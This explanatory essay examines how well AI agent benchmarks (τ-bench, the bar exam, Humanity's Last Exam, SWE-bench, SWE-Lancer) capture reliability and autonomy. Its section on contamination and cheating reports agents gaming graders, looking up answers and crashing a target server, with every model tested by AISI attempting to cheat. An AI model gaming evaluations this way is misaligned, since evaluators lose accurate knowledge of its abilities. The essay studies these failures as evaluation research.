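# Do AI agent benchmarks capture reliability and autonomy?

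## What does an agent benchmark measure, and what are reliability and autonomy?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It takes an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it stops. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, which lets people compare systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and companies, researchers and governments use them to judge what work agents can do.

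Most agent benchmark scores are success rates, meaning the share of tasks an agent completes, usually from one attempt at each. Anyone deciding whether to hand work over to an agent also needs to know how reliable and autonomous it is. *Reliability* is how consistently and predictably the agent performs, and how bad its failures are. *Autonomy* is how much of the work the agent directs on its own, including working out what the user wants, planning, checking the result, and knowing when to ask or stop. A success rate may be very informative about these properties or barely informative, depending on how the benchmark works.

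### A refund request, from brief to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. She will choose whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts.

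The *task* is this request together with the criteria for success. The *environment* is everything the agent can act on or talk to: the order database, fifteen software tools for reading and changing it, and Mei Davis, played by a second language model. The agent has the shop's written policy but never sees the customer's instructions, so it has to draw them out in conversation. The *scaffold* (also called a harness) is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model can't act without one, so evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The same model can get a different score in a different scaffold.

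The *grader* is whatever determines whether the attempt succeeded. In this task, the grader is a short program with two checks. The first compares the final state of the database with the only state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow. In that state, the agent has returned the bottle and changed nothing else. The second searches the agent's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64, since the customer wanted both amounts. Each check gives 0 or 1 and the program multiplies them, so the agent must pass both. The *score* for the shop is the average result over 115 such tasks.

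An agent that only announces a refund gets no credit, which is a strength of this design. But the grader checks only the end state and those two figures. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could break the shop's policy by issuing the return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still get full marks. Graders also sometimes fail good solutions. On a flight-booking task in the successor benchmark, τ2-bench, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off, and the grader failed it. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in them.

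Other benchmarks use human experts as graders, or another language model working from a rubric. These graders can assess things a database comparison can't, such as tone or the quality of a report. But experts are slow and expensive, and a model may give the same work different grades.

### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose the shop tests two agents on ten kinds of refund request, many times each. Both agents succeed 90% of the time. Agent A handles nine kinds correctly on every attempt and always fails the tenth, say refunds on orders split between two payment cards. Agent B fails one attempt in ten on every kind, at random.

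If 1,000 requests are spread evenly across the ten kinds, each agent makes about 100 mistakes. The shop can avoid A's mistakes by sending split-card refunds to its staff, and A handles the other 900 requests correctly. B's mistakes could be among any of the requests, so the shop would have to check all 1,000 to find them.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a metric they call outcome consistency. For each task, they estimate the agent's success rate $p$ over repeated runs and compute $(2p-1)^2$. Outcome consistency is the average of these values over all the tasks.

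A task that the agent always passes or always fails contributes 1, and a task it passes half the time contributes 0. In this invented example, Agent A therefore gets 1, and Agent B, with enough runs, gets $(2 \times 0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.64$.

B has an advantage if the shop has a cheap and dependable way to spot a botched refund. The shop can then let B try again, and the second attempt will usually work, whereas A will never get a split-card refund right. This is why researchers report both pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. A's advantage also depends on the shop knowing which kind of request A fails. The shop can't learn this from a single run of each task, because A and B can easily both produce nine passes and one failure.

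Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues adopted from engineering in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. *Robustness* is whether performance holds up when someone rewords the request or a tool times out. *Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. Agent B could still be useful if it accurately flagged its doubtful refunds, because the shop would only have to check those. *Safety*, in their narrow sense, is how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how much damage follows. They give the example of two file-management agents with the same 80% success rate, one of which occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder while the other occasionally deletes documents for good.

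Engineers have a stricter definition of reliability: the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can apply it to agents yet, because the field hasn't agreed on what counts as a failure or what mix of requests an agent will receive. They offer their twelve metrics as a working substitute, but concede that the choice of metrics is partly subjective and that more consistency isn't always better. A brainstorming tool, for example, shouldn't produce the same ideas every time.

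Even as agents get more capable, their consistency needs to be measured separately unless they succeed 100% of the time, which makes them consistent by definition. An average success rate of 90%, as with A and B, doesn't show how consistent an agent is.

### Being able to work alone and being allowed to

Suppose the shop sets up the same agent in two ways. In the first, the agent drafts each refund and a clerk approves it. In the second, the agent issues the refund itself. The model, tools and skill are identical, but the agent has more autonomy in the second.

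*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to act without user involvement, and treats it as a design decision separate from capability. The paper shows this by describing how one agent, with the same model, tools, computer and research request, would work at five levels of user involvement.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses two scales, one for an agent's inherent technical ability and one for the autonomy that an organisation allows it. Ability informs how much autonomy the agent is allowed but doesn't determine it. For example, a shop might cap refunds at $100 even though its agent could process any amount. A highly capable agent can therefore have a very narrow *scope*, which is the set of things it is authorised to do and access.

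An agent may be allowed less autonomy than it can handle. In February 2026, Anthropic argued from records of its coding agent, Claude Code, that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion. An agent can also be given more autonomy than it can handle, which is more worrying for a business that has to pay for the refunds its agent issues.

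Benchmarks mostly measure capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, observe that the field has no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy, and according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most attempts to evaluate it fall back on capability benchmarks. *Defining AI Agents* follows Feng and colleagues in proposing to measure how much user involvement an agent requests. τ-bench partly measures this, since the agent must question the customer. In many other benchmarks, the agent gets a complete brief, delivers once and can't ask questions, so it can score highly without knowing when it should ask.

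### When nobody reviews the output

How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether it assists a person or replaces one. Rabanser and colleagues call these augmentation and automation. If a programmer reads a suggested change before accepting it, a bad suggestion wastes some time, but if an agent issues refunds unattended, every error reaches a customer. An agent that is right 90% of the time and fails unpredictably otherwise could therefore be a good assistant but an unacceptable replacement.

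In one of their cases, Air Canada's public chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told him and ordered it to pay damages.

In *New Paper*, a summary of the study for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that the pattern of failures would stop mattering at an average success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work. For a business handling 10,000 requests a day, a 90% success rate would mean 1,000 errors daily, 99.9% would mean ten, and 99.999% would mean one every ten days. The threshold is their judgement, not a measurement, and they acknowledge that people might come to tolerate a 1% error rate even if the errors are random. That seems quite plausible for refunds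 on water bottles, but much less so for an agent with write access to a company's production database.

Human review is also an imperfect safeguard. It takes time on every request, and a clerk who has approved fifty correct refunds in a row probably reads the next one less carefully. So the lower standard for assistants is justified only if reviewers actually check the work.

### Construct validity

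A test has *construct validity* if it measures what people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is always judged for a particular claim. A high score on the refund tasks is good evidence that an agent can bring a simulated shop's database to the right state. It is weaker evidence that the agent follows company policy, because the grader does not check the confirmation step. It is even weaker evidence that the agent could run a returns desk, because Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that only one outcome was possible, and real customers' requests are less clear-cut.

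*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, selected from 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Twenty-nine experts assessed the 445 papers using a common set of questions. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure of its subject, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

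The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers assessing the same paper showed moderate agreement (0.524, on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review includes papers only through 2024 and can miss benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It is better evidence about common practice in the field than about any particular agent benchmark.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmark labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" correspond to distinct abilities. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If the abilities are distinct, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Often they didn't. This may be because better models tend to be better at everything, but in that case the separate labels add little information.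 The tasks were all single exchanges without tools, so the study gives some reason to distrust the labels on agent benchmarks but doesn't test them directly.

### Contamination and cheating

A score can also mislead when the benchmark is well designed for its purpose.

*Contamination* happens when a model has seen test material during training. The model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Bean and colleagues think this is likely even when developers act in good faith. They add that heavy use of a benchmark can have a similar effect, because researchers gradually settle on techniques that suit it. Their example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Models scored significantly lower on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that contamination had raised the original scores. The usual remedy is to keep some tasks private.

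*Cheating* happens during the test itself, when an agent satisfies the grader without doing the task. A refund agent would be cheating if it found the file with the expected database state and copied it, as would a coding agent that disabled the tests it was supposed to pass. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the logs of past evaluations at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found agents both looking up answers and gaming the grader. They call looking up answers "solution contamination", although it has nothing to do with training. On two public benchmarks, each type of cheating they found produced a success in 0.1% to 0.3% of logs. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark the figure was 4.8%, because agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the specific vulnerability the task called for. These rates are lower bounds.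 A few tenths of a percent barely changes a score, but 4.8% could easily reverse the order of two closely matched models.

Neither definition requires the model to have bad intent. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, explains in a background page that only the evaluator's intent matters for measurement, because an unintended solution invalidates the result whether or not the model "knew" it was breaking a rule. Models also attempt to cheat far more often than those success rates suggest. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time.

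### From exams to whole projects

Over time, the tasks in prominent benchmarks have moved closer to paid work, which has made grading harder. Researchers first gave language models exams written for people, such as medical licensing questions, and marked them against an answer key. Later benchmarks used coding tasks from real projects. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, gives an agent a reported problem from a popular Python project, then runs the project's own tests to check whether the agent fixed it without breaking anything else. Tests like these can't grade professional deliverables such as reports and presentations, so GDPval has experienced professionals compare the AI's work with a human professional's. The Remote Labor Index makes a similar comparison for whole freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the one a client paid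 for.

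## What did exam scores show about the ability to do a job?

Exams were a convenient first test for language models because a model could take one without tools, the marking scheme already existed, and thousands of people had taken the same exam. The best-known result came from the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The exam is split into two halves, each worth 200 points. One half has 200 multiple-choice questions. In the other, candidates write six essays and complete two practical exercises, such as drafting a memo from supplied documents. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270.

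In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 beat random guessing on the multiple-choice half of the exam but fell short of a pass. OpenAI released GPT-4 three months later. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company reported that GPT-4 scored 298 on the bar exam, around the 90th percentile of test-takers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th.

A percentile depends on who the other test-takers are, and OpenAI didn't document how it calculated this one. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the percentile fits a chart from the February 2019 Illinois exam. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and repeat candidates score much lower than first-timers. Martínez then compared GPT-4's score with those of other groups of test-takers.

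| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time candidates | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| People who passed | ~45th | ~69th | ~15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because the exam's administrators don't publish percentiles and Martínez had to assume that scores follow a normal distribution. He places GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of people who passed in his abstract, but at the 45th in his results section. The 45th fits GPT-4's score of 298 better, because his conversion table has 300 points at the 48th percentile and 290 at the 31st.

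The researchers who first gave GPT-4 the bar exam reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Both sides agree that GPT-4 passed. It scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, and Martínez accepts that it could have failed only if the essay marks were wildly inaccurate. But he doubts that the essay marks are reliable. The graders were lawyers from the research team, who compared GPT-4's answers with sample good answers. They didn't report using an official rubric or having the training that bar examiners get.

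The multiple-choice result held up much better. In Martínez's replication, GPT-4 got 75.6% of questions right on average over 50 runs, almost exactly the original 75.7%. But its score depended a lot on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% with a bare instruction to answer the question and 79.5% with detailed instructions and worked examples. Among people who passed the exam, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. It is hard to say which percentile reflects GPT-4's real standing among lawyers.

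GPT-4 did worst on the essays, the part of the exam that looks most like legal work. Martínez also points out that the exam covers general principles rather than any particular state's law, and that training on a huge amount of text effectively gives a model reference material in a closed-book exam. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a legal scholar's study of language models in practice, adds that passing the exam once gives limited insight into how a model would handle real legal problems.

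### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

Researchers had also been writing exams specifically for models. MMLU, from 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam* describes GPQA Diamond as 198 harder multiple-choice questions written by people with PhDs. The "GP" stands for "Google-proof", because the questions are meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. The score on both tests is the percentage of correct answers.

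By the time the best models passed 90% on MMLU, the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI responded with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, which they and their contributors presented in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The tasks include translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and stating how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports (Riemer and Peter, *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, 2026).

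About a quarter of the questions in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) are multiple choice. The rest need a short answer, which a language model typically compares with the answer key. To remove questions that a web search could easily answer, the company looked for ones that a model got right with search but wrong without it, then checked each by hand.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement listed GPQA Diamond scores for six recent models. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 96.0%, and none scored below 92.6%.

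Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are lower and depend heavily on whether the model can use tools such as web search. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published a comparison, which ProPakistani reproduced. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3% without tools and 63.0% with them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.5% and 58.0%, and Moonshot's own Kimi K3 scored 43.5% and 56.0%. DeepSeek reported a larger gain for its V4 Pro model, from 42.7% without tools to 60.0% with them.

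OpenAI lists more recent scores with tools of 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. The highest score on LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* page in late October was 70.0%, which Moonshot reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers supplied most of these numbers, and the page usually doesn't record the scaffold they used, so small differences between models don't mean much.

Evaluators are already relying less on exam scores. By late October 2026, the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis had moved GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam to a list of legacy tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. It kept a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, run without tools, as 10% of its overall index. Tasks that require the model to use tools now make up most of the index.

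### When the public used the models

Medical licensing questions are another popular exam for models, and medicine offers a direct test of whether exam knowledge turns into useful help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read up to two of ten everyday medical scenarios, chose what to do on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought were relevant.

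Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group was about as good as the people using the models at choosing what to do, and significantly better at naming a relevant condition.

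The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Many users also failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct.

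Some of the advice was also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Exam scores didn't predict these failures. MedQA is a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and Bean and colleagues selected 236 of its questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. Exam scores and users' results were largely uncorrelated across the 30 combinations of model and scenario. But some scenarios had as few as six matching questions, so the lack of correlation is probably partly noise.

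The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. Scores on agent benchmarks such as τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer, could be too optimistic for the same reason, although a customer returning a water bottle may be easier to simulate than a worried patient.

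The experiment is strong evidence that a model capable of giving the right answer can still fail to help someone. It is much weaker evidence about what current models would do, because the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and newer models may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms. The participants were also reading about an illness rather than experiencing it themselves.

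The gap also doesn't show that an agent working alone would do as badly as these pairs did. An agent that books the appointment itself doesn't need the user to choose between its suggestions. But it still needs to find out what is wrong, and the models did best when somebody had already written that down.

### What an exam removes from a job

In an exam, someone else has already identified the problem. A bar exam question states the relevant facts and asks something that has an answer. But a client might bring a lawyer a box of documents and a complaint about the wrong person, and working out the legal question can be most of the job.

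Exam questions are also quick to answer. Candidates have six hours for the 200 multiple-choice questions on the bar exam, or under two minutes each, and a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. But an agent that misreads a contract in the first hour of a day-long task may base the rest of its work on that mistake.

Tools are easier to add, as the higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam show. But looking up a fact to answer a question is very different from changing a customer's records or running software, where the agent's actions alter what it has to deal with next.

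Finally, a wrong answer on these exams only loses a mark, however much harm it would do on the job. Telling someone with a brain haemorrhage to lie down loses the same mark as recommending a GP appointment to someone with a cold. Exam designers can partly fix this. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses a knowledge test that scores how often a model makes up an answer separately from how often it is right, but the test doesn't measure how much damage a made-up answer would do.

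Human exams also leave out most of these things, yet employers still find them useful. Someone who passes the bar has usually spent years in law school and has a lifetime's practice at asking questions and noticing when something is off, so the exam doesn't need to test that. A model can pass without this background, which is why, according to Texas A&M (2026), the Humanity's Last Exam researchers describe human exams as designed for "a very different kind of learner".

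OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra may be a recent example. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He bases this judgement on his own impressions and other users' reactions, not on measurements.

### How far exam scores carry over to other tasks

The best argument for exams is that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. Desai and colleagues' rankings, for example, often agreed across supposedly different abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, relies on this pattern to combine many benchmarks into one number for each model. If something like general capability underlies the scores, we can learn a good deal from a cheap exam about how a model will do on expensive tasks that nobody has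 tested it on.

Comparing models by exam score works well when the difference is large. Even by Martínez's estimates, GPT-4 was at the 62nd percentile of first-time bar candidates and GPT-3.5 was at the 2nd, so it would have been reasonable to expect GPT-4 to be better at most other things. The size of the improvement was harder to predict. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 gained about 80 percentile points on the bar exam, about 48 on the law school admission test and none on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admission test.

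Exam scores show much less about the ability to do a job when comparing the best models. OpenAI's September table includes both exams and Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent carries out tasks on a computer's command line and software tests check the result.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% | 57.9% |
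| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | – | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | – | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% | 44.5% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks second on GPQA Diamond and last on Terminal-Bench. Across the six models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is about 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. GPT-6 Astra has the lowest of the four scores on Humanity's Last Exam and the highest on Terminal-Bench.

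Six models are too few to establish that the correlation is zero, and OpenAI chose which results to publish. More importantly, these models all score near the top of GPQA Diamond, within 3.4 percentage points of each other. That is about seven questions out of 198, so luck could easily change the order. Adding much weaker models would probably produce a correlation. But a company choosing an agent today is probably comparing models like these six, and their GPQA scores would be almost no help.

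Even a strong correlation would only connect one average success rate with another. It wouldn't show whether a model gets the same questions right each time. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of consistency on questions most people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but only 85.8% on average when they had to answer every repeat and every close variant of a question correctly.

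## What does passing a coding benchmark prove?

Coding benchmarks include much of what exams leave out. The agent has tools, its edits change the code it has to work with next, and the task is one somebody needed done. Grading also takes little effort, because a program can run the finished code and check the result. SWE-bench, released in 2023, became one of the most popular benchmarks of this kind.

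### One bug, from report to hidden tests

SWE-bench takes its tasks from twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Users who find a bug describe it in a post called an *issue*. A programmer then writes a *patch*, a set of edits to the code, and submits it as a *pull request*. The project's maintainers review it and decide whether to merge it into the official version.

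OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from SymPy, an algebra library. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The agent gets the text of this report and a copy of SymPy's code from before the fix. It reads and edits files, and when it stops, the grader runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen.

The first set of tests comes from the pull request that fixed the bug. These tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Here, the test gives `kernS` the same input and checks that the answer is correct. The second set contains tests of other features, which passed both before and after the original fix. If one of them now fails, the agent's patch has broken something. The agent solves a task only if every test in both sets passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

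A pass on this task is good evidence that the crash is gone and that the features with existing tests still work. But the grader doesn't check whether other programmers could read the patch, whether the agent wrote its own test, or whether it edited unrelated files.

### What SWE-bench Verified changed

Many of the original tasks were much less fair. In one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reported that a function accepted an option called `copy` but ignored it, and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" After some discussion, the project's maintainers decided to phase out the option and agreed on the wording of a warning. The hidden test passes only if the code produces that exact warning. An agent that sensibly made the option work would fail, as would one that worded the warning differently.

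In 2024, OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for problems like this. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious flaw. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might fail a valid solution. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. It then worked with SWE-bench's creators to release 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

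OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified with its best scaffold, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench. Part of the increase comes from Verified's larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing impossible tasks seems to have raised the score too.

The tasks that remained are short. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

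### Flawed tests and remembered answers

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. At least 59.4% of the tasks were flawed.

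The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. In one task for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the issue, so any correct patch that used a different name failed immediately. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. For example, one SymPy pull request had fixed three issues, but the agent saw only one of them and had to pass the tests for all three.

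These percentages apply to tasks that a strong model often failed, where flawed tests are more likely. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500-task benchmark is flawed. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. If nobody could legitimately solve those 82 tasks, a perfect agent would score about 84%, and a model at 80.9% would be close to the limit.

Contamination can raise a score that flawed tests have lowered by rejecting good work. OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, depended on a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

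OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with questions about the benchmark's tasks. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini did this for one task when given only the task's ID number.

The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. OpenAI didn't establish that models solved all 31 from memory, since a model can sometimes guess what a hidden test checks. Still, these tasks make it hard to tell whether a gain of a few points comes from better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

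Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Coding agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

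Some of these tasks had the same problem as the pylint one. Others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers thought this was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the 4.1% that the agent-led review found.

The top score also suggests that models pass many broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 of the 731 tasks, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound. At least 56 of the passes must therefore have been on broken tasks, because the tests were too lenient or because the model guessed or remembered what the tests checked for.

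OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. But it published the descriptions and tests behind its main SWE-bench Verified examples, so anyone can compare the pylint test with the issue and see that the issue never mentions `get_annotation`.

### A million dollars of freelance jobs

Another approach is to measure coding work by what someone paid for it. *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth $1 million in total. The jobs range from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features.

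In the engineering tasks, the agent has to write code, which the grader checks with end-to-end tests that use the finished application as a customer would. Experienced engineers verified each test three times. eWeek's *OpenAI SWE-Lancer Research* reports that the tests run through Playwright, which automates a web browser. A test that clicks a button and checks what appears on the screen doesn't depend on function names, so it should avoid the pylint problem.

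In the management tasks, the model reads several proposals for solving a problem and picks one. It succeeds if it picks the same proposal as the job's original manager. This is a weaker test because a model can sometimes guess correctly, and another proposal might have worked just as well.

The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 26.2% of the engineering tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of agent research. Expensify, the company that paid for the jobs, puts the model's earnings at $403,000 of a possible $1 million. The percentages appear to come from the public part of the benchmark, called Diamond, while the dollar figure covers all of it, so neither can be calculated from the other.

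The dollar total combines writing code with choosing between proposals, and a single $32,000 feature counts for as much as 640 bug fixes at $50 each. The total is also based on what clients paid people to do the work, which may be very different from what anyone would pay for the AI's version.

Scores on the engineering tasks have since risen sharply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports scores on the public engineering tasks of 81.4% for GPT‑5.3‑Codex, 76.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 74.6% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's September table for GPT-6 Astra doesn't include SWE-Lancer.

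The 81.4% isn't directly comparable with Claude's 26.2%. According to a July 2025 update to Miserendino, Wang and colleagues' *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (2025), OpenAI revised the tasks so that they no longer need an internet connection, which had been a major source of variation in the scores. The revision probably doesn't explain most of the 55-point difference, but nobody can say exactly how much is due to better models.

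The jobs are also less varied than "1,400 freelance jobs" suggests. Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer* page describes a version that other researchers can run, with 198 engineering and 265 management tasks, all from one code repository. The repository belongs to Expensify, an expense-tracking software company, which says it paid for every task in the full benchmark. A high score is therefore good evidence about work on one large application. An agent might do much worse on a client's undocumented website, or better on a small new program.

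SWE-Lancer also leaves out much of what freelancers do. A freelancer has to find the job and persuade the client to hire them, but the agent starts with the job already assigned and never talks to the client. According to eWeek, the researchers wrote prompts based on the Upwork posts and supplied a sample of the project's code. The agent delivers once, whereas a client who didn't like the result would usually ask for changes. It also doesn't have to fix a feature that stops working months later. The Remote Labor Index has people judge the result, but most benchmarks of paid work share at least some of these gaps.

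### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

Tests can also pass on code that a project's maintainers wouldn't want. Two studies by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, compared test results with human judgement.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the programmers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

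METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches, four of which had passed all the tests. None was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. One had passed every test even though its main function was wrong. METR estimated that the four patches would each need an average of 26 minutes of work.

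Four patches is a very small sample, and the reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects. They called the repair times very rough estimates. Both projects have unusually high standards, so a patch their maintainers would reject might be fine for a small company's internal tool.

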